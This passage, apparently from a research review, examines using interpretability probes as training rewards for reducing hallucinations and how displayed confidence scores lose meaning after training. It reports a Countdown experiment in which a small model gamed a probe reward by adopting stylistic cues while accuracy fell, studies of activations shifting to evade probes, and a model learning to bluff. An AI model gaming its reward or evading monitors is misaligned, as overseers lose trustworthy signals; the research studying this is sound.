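The first 300 training steps needed about 9.8 million grades. Prasad and colleagues estimate that the probes supplied them for $3,818 in computation, while Gemini would have cost at least $344,064 in web-search fees alone. The claim that the probes are about 90 times cheaper is based on this comparison, which leaves out the cost of the labels used to train them. At the same fee per request, grading the 660,000 repairs used to train the reward probes would have cost about $23,000, and checking the items used to train the monitor would have added nearly $40,000. The saving in a first training run is therefore much less than ninetyfold, though later runs can reuse the probes.

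The side effects on other tasks appear small. Nine of ten standard benchmark scores changed by one point or less, and the tenth, MMLU, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. However, the researchers' test setup gave the original Gemma much lower scores than Google had published, such as 23.3% instead of 83.8% on a set of mathematics problems, so it might miss some loss of ability. Gemini rated the trained model's answers better than the original's on 50.9% of 999 prompts.

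The main weakness of the evaluation is that Gemini supplied the labels for all four probes and then measured the final result. If it wrongly accepts a certain kind of repair, the probes learn to reward that repair and the evaluation counts it as a success. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, but they don't report how often they agreed with Gemini.

Some published repairs suggest that Gemini's standard for a fix was rather loose. In an answer about cardiac arrest, the model illustrated a cause of severe blood loss with an invented car crash, including a motorway exit and a date. When repairing the answer, the model withdrew the crash and said that internal bleeding or dehydration is usually responsible, which Gemini counted as a fix. The new statement is true and more useful than the invented crash, but it replaces a specific claim with a general one, much as models did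 when developers rewarded them with a claim checker's score.

A related paper, *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026), provides some evidence that does not depend on these labels. It used a probe and a frozen copy to train models that write practice problems for another model, the solver. The reward favoured problems that the solver would solve only some of the time, and a separate check rejected invalid ones. In the final evaluation, the solver actually attempted the problems. For programming puzzles aimed at a 3-billion-parameter solver, the share of suitable problems rose from 10.1% to 20.0%.

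The gain was therefore real, although the experiment did not test hallucinations, and Watts worked on both projects. Training also concentrated the problems on a single topic. Using the lowest score from several probes reduced this narrowing and kept most of the gain. A frozen copy can thus support useful training even while the model exploits the biases of a particular probe.

### One arithmetic probe in two uses

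Yeung and Ramaswamy's experiment is a small student project for a Stanford course. It uses Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, to solve Countdown puzzles. In each puzzle, the model must write an equation that uses each of three or four given numbers exactly once and reaches a target. For example, given 97, 11 and 46 and a target of 62, one solution is 97 − 46 + 11. The prompt contains everything the model needs, so the experiment does not test factual recall, but a short program can check every answer exactly.

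The students first trained the model with this program as the reward, and its accuracy on a small test set rose from 28.6% to 53.5%. They then trained a probe on the activations at the end of the model's reasoning to predict whether its next answer would be correct. On 406 new problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.98, far higher than most hallucination detectors achieve.

The probe was very useful as a deployment-time signal. The model solved 54.9% of the problems with a single attempt and 67.0% when the system chose the attempt with the highest probe score out of 16, a gain of 12.1 points. Sampling until an attempt scored at least 0.95 gave about the same accuracy with an average of 6.3 attempts. For a similar model three times as large, choosing among 16 attempts added 8.6 points.

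The system could also use the probe's score to decide when to abstain. At a threshold of 0.86, it answered about half of the problems and got 98.0% of those right. At 0.98, it answered a third and got 99.2% right. Out of 100 problems, the lower threshold would give about 49 correct answers and one wrong one. It would also withhold at least six correct answers, since the model solves about 55 problems with a single attempt. The arithmetic probe separates right from wrong answers much more cleanly, so this tradeoff is much better than the one Obeso and colleagues found for factual questions, where a meaningful reduction in errors removed about half of the correct answers.

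The students then used the probe's score as the only reward and ran the exact checker just to monitor the result. The table shows the run that started from the model already trained on Countdown with the exact checker.

| Training step | Average probe score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 57% |
| 20 | 0.56 | 58% |
| 40 | 0.69 | 53% |
| 60 | 0.95 | 39% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 32% |

For about 30 steps, the reward seemed fairly harmless. Then the probe score rose quickly while accuracy fell. A developer without an exact checker would have seen only the rising score and might have concluded that training was going well.

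The students report losses of 25 points for this run and 22 points for one that started from the model before it had any reinforcement learning. The 25 points are the fall in accuracy during training, as in the table, while the 22 points come from comparing the first answer in each attempt on a separate test. On that test, this run lost 31 points.

### Learning the style of correct answers

To find the cause, the students counted seven stylistic features in the model's reasoning, including "let me", numbered steps and words such as "verified" and "perfect". After training with the exact checker, 15% of attempts had at least three of these features, and attempts with more of them were more often correct (correlation 0.32). The probe could therefore have learned to treat these stylistic features as evidence that a solution was correct.

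After the probe-reward run that started from the earlier model, every attempt had at least three features, and the correlation with correctness was only 0.03. One attempt opened with a promise to analyse the problem "step by step" and then used the number 97 twice. Another used all its numbers correctly but reached 84 instead of the target of 25.

The other run instead got a high score by writing many answers to the same problem. Yeung and Ramaswamy did not test whether adding the stylistic features alone would raise an ordinary wrong answer's probe score. Style is a convincing part of the explanation, but other factors may contribute.

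The same bias does much less harm when the system chooses among 16 existing attempts, because the model has not learned to imitate the style and style is still somewhat informative about correctness. Reinforcement learning keeps generating new attempts and reinforcing those that score high, until every attempt has the style and style no longer helps distinguish correct attempts from incorrect ones. The students suggest training the probe on correct and incorrect solutions rewritten in the same neutral style, but did not try it.

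### Designs that keep the exact checker

The students also tested safer ways to use the probe in training. One multiplies the probe's score by the exact checker's score, which is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong but readable one and 0 for no readable answer. The reward for a wrong answer can therefore never exceed 0.1, whatever its probe score. Accuracy on the first answer was 61.1% with this method and 58.3% with the exact checker alone, but the difference was not statistically significant when the students counted one attempt per problem.

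This design limits the damage from probe errors but does not eliminate it. A wrong answer with a probe score of 1 receives a reward of 0.1, more than the 0.05 that a correct answer receives with a probe score of 0.05. Among correct answers, those written in a style the probe scores highly still receive more reward.

Another design samples eight attempts, keeps the four with the highest probe scores and rewards them using only the exact checker. Accuracy was 59.8%, again not significantly different. The average number of answers per attempt fell from 1.83 to 0.91. Yeung and Ramaswamy describe this as committing early to an answer, but an average of 0.91 also means at least 9% of attempts contained no answer.

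In a third design, the probe only helps estimate how well the model should do on a problem. Training algorithms of this kind compare each attempt's reward with a baseline, usually the average reward of the other attempts at the same problem. The students propose using the average probe score of the other attempts instead:

advantage of attempt i = exact score of attempt i − average probe score of the other attempts

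The advantage for attempt i does not include that attempt's own probe score, so on average the model gains nothing by raising the score. A bad probe would make training less efficient but would not change the training goal. The students wrote the code for this design but did not run the comparison.

None of these designs would work unchanged for long factual answers, which have no practical exact checker. A developer could use a claim checker instead, but its errors would then affect the reward.

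### Possible reasons for the different results

The experiments differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot isolate a single cause. Some explanations nevertheless fit the evidence better than others.

The Goodfire team always used activations from the original model. The Stanford students also used a frozen copy, but replaced it each round with the latest version of the trained model, so changes in the weights could affect later rewards. This may have contributed to the failure, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, because the activations of a permanently frozen copy would also have reflected the misleading stylistic features.

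To test whether training had changed the model's internal processing, the students added the direction that raises the probe's score to the model's activations. Before training on the probe score, this had no clear effect on accuracy. After training, at one strength, accuracy was 8.3 percentage points higher than with a random change. But the test used only 97 problems, so the difference is about eight answers, too few to establish that training had changed how the model used this direction.

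Differences in what the reward covered explain the opposite results more convincingly. In the Stanford experiment, the probe scored the whole attempt, and no other check restrained the model. In RLFR, the reward covered only a short repair to a claim that the monitor had already flagged. Separate checks rejected vague or unreadable repairs, and raising the probe score above 0.95 brought no further reward.

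The Goodfire model could also earn a reward easily and honestly by admitting that it did not know. By step 60, it was correctly retracting about 50% of the hallucinations caught, compared with 13% before training. The share it corrected had fallen slightly by then and improved only later. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the intended behaviour was easier than fooling the probe. A commenter on the online essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues more generally that a safeguard only has to be harder to defeat than the desired behaviour is to learn.

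Countdown offered no reward for admitting ignorance, and getting better at arithmetic is harder than adopting a style. Improvement was still possible, since the exact checker raised the earlier model's accuracy by about 25 points in 100 steps. The probe reward lowered accuracy from the same starting point with the same training settings. A good alternative must therefore be both possible and easy for the model to find.

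Model size might also matter, since Gemma is 24 times as large as the Stanford model. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found no hallucination signal in the activations of models with fewer than 400 million parameters. But the Stanford model is slightly larger than that, and its probe worked extremely well before being used as the reward. The students did not repeat the reward experiment on their larger model, so nobody knows whether a larger size would have prevented the failure.

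Goodfire trained for 360 steps with 32,768 repairs in each, while the Stanford runs had 100 steps with a batch size of 128 and began to fail well before the end, so longer training cannot explain the difference. The Stanford students used a learning rate ten times as high and put much less weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. These settings may have let the model move more quickly into text that the probe was not trained on.

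The type of probe may also explain the opposite results. The Stanford probe read the activations at one token, while Goodfire's reward probes combined information from the whole repair. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that simple probes, which averaged all tokens or read only the last one, became unreliable as answers grew longer during training. The researchers therefore switched to probes that learn which tokens matter most.

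The most useful next experiment would be to repeat the Countdown training with a copy that stays frozen throughout. Adding Goodfire's other safeguards one at a time would then show which of them helps.

### Whether the probe stays accurate

The LessWrong post *goodfire and training on interpretability* repeats a frequent objection to this kind of training, that optimising a model against a tool for reading its internals eventually makes the tool less reliable. The Stanford probe is a clear example, as its average score went from 12 points below the model's accuracy to 67 points above it. Nearly every attempt then scored close to 1, so the probe could hardly have separated right answers from wrong ones, although the students do not report its AUROC after this training.

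Goodfire reports that its reward probes still worked after training. When the probes chose the best of 32 repairs by the trained model, about 55% of the caught hallucinations were handled correctly, whether the probes read the trained model's activations or the frozen copy's. A developer can therefore run the probes on the trained model without also keeping the frozen copy in memory.

This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Choosing among 32 repairs instead of taking the first raised the untrained model's success rate from 17% to 31%, but raised the trained model's only from 52% to 55%. The trained model's 32 attempts may have become very similar, or the probes may be unable to detect its remaining failures. Getting the same result from both sets of activations is consistent with either explanation. The researchers did not publish the AUROC of the reward probes on the trained model's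 repairs, which would have been a more direct test.

The monitor's probes did not supply the reward, so its steady precision and recall are also not evidence that a probe stays accurate when used as a reward. They do suggest that a developer can train with some probes and keep others for detecting errors. A probe's precision will still tend to fall as the model makes fewer errors, even if the probe is just as good at recognising them.

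Wehner and Fritz (2025) tested the question more directly in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*. They sampled five replies from Gemma-3-1B to each of 10,000 toxic comments. They picked the least and most toxic reply to each comment with a probe, then used direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer the less toxic one. For comparison, they also trained models on preferences from ten probes or from a classifier that reads only the text. After training, they tested the probes used in fine-tuning, other probes that were not used, and new probes trained on the fine-tuned model.

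| Source of the preferences | Toxic replies | AUROC, probes used in training | AUROC, other existing probes | AUROC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The original model gave toxic replies to 23% of the test comments, so training with the probes reduced toxicity. The probes stayed accurate, and more so than probes did after training with the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to prefer one reply over another encourages the model to preserve the internal differences that the probes detect.

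A simpler reason may be that the probe scored all the replies before training began. It never scored the model's new replies, so the model could not keep finding text that the probe misjudged. In the Stanford experiment, the probe scored new replies throughout training. In related work, Cundy and Gleave found that training with a lie detector was safest when the detector was accurate and the trained model stayed close to the original.

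The toxicity results come from a single run of a small model. The toxicity rates are based on 100 comments, so the difference between 11% and 15% is four replies. Toxicity is also easier to recognise from the text than a false date or an invented citation. The experiment shows that a probe can remain accurate after its scores have influenced the training data, but it gives little reason to expect the same of hallucination probes.

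Wehner and Fritz also tried adding the probe's score directly to the loss during ordinary fine-tuning on toxic comments, so that training could change the activations to lower the score. The share of toxic replies rose to 35%, compared with 38% without the penalty, so the probe helped only a little. The probe's AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 without the penalty. A new probe trained afterwards reached 0.973, so the model still represented toxicity in a way that a simple probe could detect.

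Reinforcement learning can also make a model less honest without affecting a probe that is not part of the reward. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a model on logic problems with a reward that sometimes favoured an unproven claim over an honest attempt. In some runs, the model learned to bluff, but on one set of problems a linear probe trained beforehand could still identify the true answer.

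A developer whose probe has become unreliable could therefore try training a new one on labelled answers from the changed model. Replacing the probe repeatedly during training may be riskier. Another argument in the comments on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* is that a model trained against a series of new probes may develop activations that are hard for any probe to read, while a single fixed probe probably leaves enough information for a replacement. The toxicity results are consistent with the claim about a fixed probe. Wolf and colleagues updated a probe during training, but they did so to make the practice problems more varied, so the effect on later hallucination probes remains unknown.

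## How training changes the meaning of a displayed score

A developer who trains a model to hallucinate less may keep showing users scores from the same detector. Even if the detector hasn't changed and the model hasn't learned to fool it, a score of 0.70 may no longer mean a 70% chance of a hallucination, because that chance depends on how many of the model's claims are false and which false claims remain.

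### A thousand claims before and after training

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 200 are false. The detector flags 120 of the false claims (60%) and 40 of the true ones (5%), so 75% of its flags are right. The 80 false claims it misses make up 9.5% of the 840 unflagged claims.

The developer then trains the model, which halves the number of false claims. In case A, the training signal is unrelated to the displayed detector, and training removes false claims evenly, whether or not the detector would have flagged them. In case B, the displayed detector supplies the reward. A false claim that the detector misses already gets a high reward, so training does little to remove it. Suppose training removes 100 of the 120 false claims that the detector catches and none of the 80 that it misses.

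Both cases assume that a true claim replaces each false claim removed, so the total stays at 1,000, and that the detector still flags 5% of true claims.

| | Before training | Case A: independent signal | Case B: displayed detector as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| False claims flagged | 120 | 60 | 20 |
| True claims flagged | 40 | 45 | 45 |
| Precision of flags | 75% | 57% | 31% |
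| Recall of false claims | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| False claims among those without flags | 9.5% | 4.5% | 8.6% |

The model is equally accurate in both cases. In case A, the detector works as well as it did before training. Its flags are right less often only because there are fewer false claims to find, and a claim without a flag is about half as likely to be false as before. In case B, training removed only errors that the detector can catch, so more than two thirds of the flags are false alarms, and a claim without a flag is almost as likely to be false as it was before training.

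The 100 claims really did become true, so this selection effect involves no reward hacking. But reward hacking could look almost the same to a developer who checks only flagged claims. Suppose training instead leaves those 100 claims false but pushes their scores below the threshold. The detector then flags 60 claims, 33% of them correctly, compared with 65 claims and 31% in case B. But 19% of the unflagged claims are now false, which the developer can discover only by checking some of them.

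Different assumptions change the figures but not the pattern. If the model deletes false claims instead of replacing them, precision is 60% in case A and 33% in case B, and the share of unflagged claims that are false stays at 9.5% in case B. The false-alarm rate may also change, since a reward for low scores favours true claims that score low. If that rate fell to 2% in case B, precision would be 53%, but recall would still be 20%.

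### Correcting a probability for a new base rate

Suppose the detector gives a probability as well as a flag, and its probabilities were well calibrated before training. Out of every 100 claims that scored 0.70, 70 were false and 30 were true. In case A, training halves the number of false claims at every score, so the 70 become 35. The number of true claims rises from 800 to 900 overall, so the 30 at this score become about 34. Now 35 of the 69 claims at this score are false, so the detector should display about 0.51 instead of 0.70.

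The same correction works for any score if the developer uses odds, which are p/(1 − p) for a probability p:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

The base rate fell from 20% to 10%, so its odds fell from 0.25 to 0.111, which is 0.444 times the original odds. A score of 0.70 has odds of 2.33. Multiplying by 0.444 gives odds of 1.04, or a probability of 0.51. The same formula correctly converts the flags' precision from 75% to 57%.

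To use this correction, the developer needs only the new base rate, which can be estimated from a random sample of labelled claims. With 500 independent claims and a true rate of 10%, the estimate would usually fall between about 7.4% and 12.6%. The corrected value for a score of 0.70 would then lie between 0.43 and 0.57, which is rough but much better than leaving it at 0.70.

The formula assumes that training has not changed the distribution of scores among either false or true claims. In case B, it has changed for false claims. The formula would still give the same results as in case A, so it would overstate the risk for flagged claims (57% instead of the real 31%) and understate it for the rest (4.5% instead of 8.6%). Changing the base rate would not fix both errors, because correcting one would make the other worse.

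The developer also can't work out the right probabilities from the new base rate and the old scores. If training removed five sixths of the false claims at every score above the threshold, a claim scored 0.70 would now have about a 0.26 probability of being false. If training mostly removed the false claims with the highest scores, that probability would be higher. A claim scored 0.10, below the threshold, would have about a 0.09 probability of being false, but the formula that adjusts for the new base rate gives 0.05.

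### Detectors after fine-tuning and model updates

Case A assumes that training on an independent signal does not change the detector's recall. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar assumption in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*. They fine-tuned three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on reference answers to short questions and compared seven detectors before and after. None of the detectors was used in the training.

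With the lighter fine-tuning methods, accuracy rose by at most about six points, but some detectors changed more. For Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.79 to about 0.88. Detectors based on agreement among samples, or on the probability the model gives to its whole answer, improved on average in every setting. Average single-token entropy became a worse detector for two of the three models on TriviaQA. New probes trained on the fine-tuned models were slightly to clearly better than the original probes on TriviaQA, but worse on another set of questions for all three models.

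Fine-tuning can change which detector's score a developer should display. For Qwen2.5-3B on TriviaQA, the probability of the whole answer ranked sixth of the seven detectors before fine-tuning and first afterwards.

Hu and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to more uniform answers, whose lengths varied less from sample to sample. To check this, they gave the original Llama model a few short example answers in the prompt. This did not improve semantic entropy on two of the datasets, but on the third it raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.77, most of the gain from fine-tuning, so their explanation seems incomplete. A higher AUROC also doesn't mean that the old probabilities are still right.

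A small shift in the distribution of a score can greatly change how many answers a fixed threshold flags. *Thinking, Faithful and Stable* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning lowered the average entropy of a model's reasoning from 0.431 to 0.405 and its standard deviation from 0.102 to 0.085. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, a rule that flagged answers more than one standard deviation above the old average would have flagged about 16% of answers before training and 7% afterwards. Some of that drop might reflect better answers, but it is impossible to tell how much from entropy alone.

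Replacing a model with a successor can have the same effect on a probe. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to detect harmful requests, not hallucinations, and applied them unchanged to later versions, including some fine-tuned on the reasoning of a stronger model. On a separate test set, the AUROC for these reasoning models differed from that for the base models by between −0.015 and +0.042. At the default threshold, however, the probes wrongly flagged 38% to 68% of alarming but harmless requests on the reasoning models, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models. The false-alarm rate therefore changed even though the ranking hardly did, contrary to the second assumption in the example.

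Some probes also become worse at ranking as the model trains. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes at one stage of pre-training to predict a model's performance on benchmark questions, then tested them at later stages. One kind of probe still had an AUROC of about 0.75 at the end, while another kind's AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

The evidence on training against the displayed detector itself is more worrying, though it comes from other tasks. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models to lower the score of a probe that detects harmful answers. With a fixed probe, the probe's training loss fell to zero, but the models still gave many harmful answers. Their activations had moved to the side that the probe classified as harmless. This resembles the version of the example in which 19%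 of unflagged claims are false.

Yeung and Ramaswamy's arithmetic probe ended up giving nearly every answer a score close to 1, and no base-rate correction can fix that. For factual claims, the size of the effect is still uncertain. Goodfire's monitor doesn't test case B, because its score was not the reward.

### A change of subject

A displayed score can also lose its meaning without any training, when users start making different kinds of requests. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines a dataset of question answering, summarization and data-to-text tasks. Human annotators found hallucinations in 52% of Llama-3-8B's answers, 22% of its summaries and 88% of the texts it wrote from structured data.

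Suppose a detector is calibrated on the questions and separates true from false equally well on all three tasks. The base-rate formula would then correct a score of 0.70 to 0.38 for a summary and to 0.94 for a text written from data. Displaying 0.70 for all three tasks would overstate the risk for summaries and understate it for texts written from data.

Dubanowska and colleagues trained a probe on this dataset that reached an AUROC of 0.80 on answers from Llama-2-7B but only 0.51, about the same as guessing, on another dataset. The 0.80 was also partly due to hallucination rates differing between tasks. A rule that flags all texts written from data and no others reached 0.71 without checking any claims. ReDeEP, a more elaborate detector based on the model's internal processing, reached 0.73 on all tasks together but only 0.40 to 0.64 on each task separately.

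Other detectors transfer better. *TriLens* (2026) describes one that tracks the uncertainty of a model's predictions from layer to layer. Its AUROC averaged 0.91 on the benchmark it was trained on and 0.85 on three others. Two rival detectors scored 0.83 and 0.78 on the training benchmark, and 0.74 and 0.68 on the others. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination detectors and their benchmarks, concludes that training a detector on more labels often improves it on familiar data but makes it transfer less well to other models and subjects.

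Even if a detector ranks requests well on a new subject, its old threshold may not be safe to use. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe requests in one dataset. In another, the same threshold caught only 19% to 34% because the unsafe requests received lower scores, although the probes still had AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.84.

### Recalibrating on fresh labels

The most direct remedy is to measure again how often claims with a given score are hallucinations. The developer takes a random sample of recent claims from the trained model, has a grader label them, sorts them into bands by score, and displays the observed share of hallucinations in each band. In case B, this would give 31% for flagged claims and 8.6% for the others. The method works whether the base rate, the distribution of scores or both have changed, because it doesn't assume that either has stayed the same.

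The labels have to come from the new model's own answers. In the experiment on harmful answers, the researchers kept their probe useful during training by passing the original labelled texts through the changed model and refitting the probe on the results. This needs no new labels and can restore a probe's ranking, but the old texts don't show how often the new model's claims are false.

About 100 labels per band would put each displayed percentage within roughly ten points of the true value, so five bands would need about 500 labels. Labelling 500 answers would cost $350 at the $0.70 per answer that Obeso and colleagues paid for automatic labels, or $2,000 at the $4 that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues estimated for human evaluation. Fewer answers might be enough because each long answer contains many claims, but errors in the same answer often occur together, so those claims provide less evidence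 than the same number of claims from separate answers.

The developer must also sample claims without flags, which takes the most work because the sample has to be large. A sample of 100 would contain about four or five false claims in case A and eight or nine in case B, a difference that chance could easily produce. In a sample of 400, the expected numbers are 18 and 34, which are much easier to tell apart.

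Bouchard and Chauhan argue that reviewing a random sample of answers is unlikely to be enough in high-risk applications, because most errors would go unreviewed. Recalibration requires less, because the sample is used only to estimate how often claims with each score are false. Developers can also use the labels from that sample to help choose a detector. Because the best single score varies by dataset, Bouchard and Chauhan combine several scores in a weighted average and tune the weights on the developer's own graded answers. Labels can also be used to check whether a detector tends to rate correct answers as more likely to be false than incorrect ones, as Cherif found for semantic entropy and two other detectors on small models.

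After training, the detector is worse at separating false claims from true ones, and recalibration cannot fix this. In case B, the recalibrated display would be accurate, but 80 of the 100 remaining false claims would show the same 8.6% probability of being false as hundreds of true claims. Flagged claims would show only 31%, so the display would no longer contain any strong warnings. The developer needs a better detector to separate the remaining errors from the true claims.

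The new percentages also become outdated when the model or its users change. A service that covers law and cooking might need separate percentages for each, because an average over both could be wrong for both. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports that some detectors that read selected neurons in the model did worse than chance on a new subject, and concludes that such detectors need new labels and retraining for each subject. The stated confidence of models rewarded for honesty also became less reliable on unfamiliar tasks.

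### A second detector kept out of training

A developer can reduce the selection effect by training on one detector's scores and displaying another's. How well this works depends on whether the two detectors catch the same errors.

Suppose that, before training, a second detector also catches 60% of the 200 false claims and flags 5% of the true ones. If it catches false claims independently of the detector used in training, it still catches 60% after training, and 57% of its flags are right, as in case A. If it catches the same claims as the training detector, its recall falls to 20%, as in case B. Real detectors will probably fall somewhere in between. If the second detector catches 90 of the 120 false claims that the training detector catches and 30 of the 80 it misses, it will catch about 45 of the 100 that remain after training, and half of its flags will be right.

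The second detector therefore still needs recalibration, because the base rate has changed and its recall may have fallen. It also has to run on every displayed answer. If it is a probe on the model that writes the answer, this adds very little computation, but training may change the activations it uses. A probe on a separate model avoids this problem because that model processes only the text, but running the second model takes more computation.

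Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on larger models did better on answers from every model they tested, so a separate large model might be worth running. But they conclude that their probes mostly capture features of factuality that different models share. If so, probes on two different models may miss many of the same errors. A probe and a search-based claim checker seem more likely to miss different errors, though these may still overlap if the probe learned from labels produced by searching the web.

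A detector kept out of the reward can still influence which weights are released. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest average score on the second detector. This selection favours errors that the detector misses, as training on its score would, though the effect is weaker than that of thousands of updates. A developer who wants to display the second detector's score should use labels or a third detector to choose between versions.

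### Grading by someone else

Recalibration and comparisons between detectors are only as accurate as the labels they use. If the grader that supplies these labels also supplied the labels for the training reward, as in the experiment by Prasad and colleagues, a false claim that it accepts can go unpenalized in training and undetected in the check, leaving the developer to see fewer errors than users do.

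A different language model with its own search tools is the cheapest independent grader, and it can be very reliable for short answers. Hu and colleagues had five people label 100 answers to TriviaQA questions, and the panel agreed with GPT-5-mini on 99 of them. Three strong models also agreed with one another on more than 97% of answers. But these questions had reference answers, which claims in a biography lack, and VERISCORE often rejected claims that people judged to be supported.

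Small grading errors matter more as the model improves. Suppose a grader recognises every false claim but also marks 5% of true claims as false. In case A, 40 of the 895 unflagged claims are false, but the grader would also mark about 43 true ones as false. The measured error rate would be 9.2% instead of 4.5%, slightly above the true rate in case B. The developer might conclude that training had produced a strong selection effect when there was none.

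People can correct for this by checking a random sample of the grader's verdicts, including the claims it accepted. This takes much less work than grading everything by hand, but the checkers need time to look for evidence and, in law or medicine, the relevant expertise. For some claims the evidence will be missing or contradictory, and the displayed percentage will have no definite meaning until the developer decides whether "unsupported" claims count as hallucinations.

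## What users do with a displayed score

With enough fresh labels, a developer can make a displayed percentage match the true rate of hallucinations. The user still has to notice the percentage, understand it and decide what to do about it.

Studies of these displays measure trust, reliance or correct decisions, which are easy to confuse. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while reliance is behaviour, such as copying an answer into a report without checking it. A decision is correct if the user accepts a true claim or rejects a false one. Accepting a false claim is over-reliance, and rejecting a true one is under-reliance. A warning that makes people distrust everything reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance, so a change in trust doesn't show whether people are deciding better.

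### From a score to a warning

The false sentence about Murakami's Nobel Prize had a hallucination score of 0.80. Many interfaces would show this as 20% confidence, but there are other ways to display it.

| Format | What the user might see | What the user still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Confidence: 20%" | Which detail is doubtful |
| Label | "Low confidence" | Whether the score was just past the threshold or far past it |
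| Highlight | The sentence on an orange background | Why it is doubtful |
| Warning in words | "I'm not sure, but Murakami won the prize" | How likely an error is |
| Link to evidence | A link to a list of Nobel laureates | Whether the list supports the sentence, until they open it |

Displaying a label instead of a score loses part of the score's advantage, because the developer has to choose the threshold. If every score above 0.5 gets the label "low confidence", the pharmacist and the crossword solver from the earlier example see the same warning for 0.55 as for 0.95.

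In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 20% of participants suggested that models consistently cite their sources, 16% wanted clear warnings about uncertainty, and several proposed a confidence score.

Commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini commonly offer citations or links, but their answers often appeal to evidence without showing any. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined real conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, which users had shared publicly or agreed to let researchers collect. Among 368,644 answers that contained something checkable and received a relevant reply, 31.9% invoked research, reports or experts, while 1.33% contained a written web address. The true share with links may be higher, because the saved records don't always preserve what was on the screen.

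A simple mark on the screen can require a lot of computation. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that answers questions about a collection of scientific papers. A language model extracts the claims from every paper before anyone asks a question. When the system writes an answer, it also extracts the answer's claims and matches them with claims and evidence from the papers. The user sees which claims in the answer lack support and which claims from the papers the answer leaves out. The server also logs users' actions, but users do not see this logging.

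### What "85% confident" means to a reader

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews, a survey and an experiment on how people judge chatbot answers. Most of the researchers worked at Meta at the time. They interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly, and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine.

All eight participants wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Suppose the chatbot writes a biography with 20 claims and displays 85% confidence. Some participants would read this as the probability that the answer is correct. Others would read it as the share of the answer that is accurate and expect three false claims. Still others would read it as the share that came from the cited source. One participant believed that high confidence meant the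 chatbot had already checked its answer: "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview.

This limits what calibration can achieve. A developer calibrates a score for one meaning, such as the probability that a single claim is false. Even a score perfectly calibrated in that sense will mislead a reader who takes it for the result of a completed check. The developer can reduce the confusion by writing "about 15 in 100 claims with this score are false" instead of "85% confident", although Warren and colleagues did not test that wording.

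Most participants preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, but some found them vague without an explanation of how the chatbot calculated them. Participants thought low confidence in a correct answer would be confusing but acceptable, while high confidence in a wrong answer would badly damage their trust. One said he would probably stop using AI if that happened.

The researchers then surveyed 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. For health advice, 79% said it was important to know when the chatbot was not confident, compared with 59% for everyday questions. All but 39 said they checked answers at least occasionally, and only 14 said they always did. They mostly looked for information online or reviewed the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common methods, even though most respondents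 said it was important to know when it was not confident. They may doubt that a chatbot can judge itself, or they may never have thought of asking.

### An experiment with 5,151 people

Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one question and one answer. The question was about snake plant care, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some people saw a correct answer and others an incorrect one. The incorrect medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

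The answer came with a confidence label, a percentage, a more prominent confidence bubble, source icons alone, source icons with a cautious or confident sentence, or nothing. The researchers chose the confidence level themselves, and the percentage was always 85% or 30%.

People rated answers shown with high confidence 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and those shown with low confidence 3.62. The effect was statistically reliable but small, about a sixth of a standard deviation. In the same analysis, correct answers also received 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, so the displayed confidence influenced ratings about as much as correctness did. The researchers found no sign that its effect differed between correct and incorrect answers, so high confidence made wrong answers look more accurate too.

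Before people learned whether the answer was right, average trust was slightly higher with labels or source icons than with percentages, but no indicator changed average trust significantly compared with showing nothing. The indicators may still have affected trust, because the average for each confidence indicator combines people who saw high confidence with people who saw low confidence. If high confidence raised trust and low confidence lowered it by the same amount, the average would not change.

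The researchers then told all participants whether the answer was correct and asked about trust again. The differences between indicators disappeared, which is understandable because someone who knows whether an answer is correct no longer needs an estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average after a correct answer and fell by 1.42 after an incorrect one.

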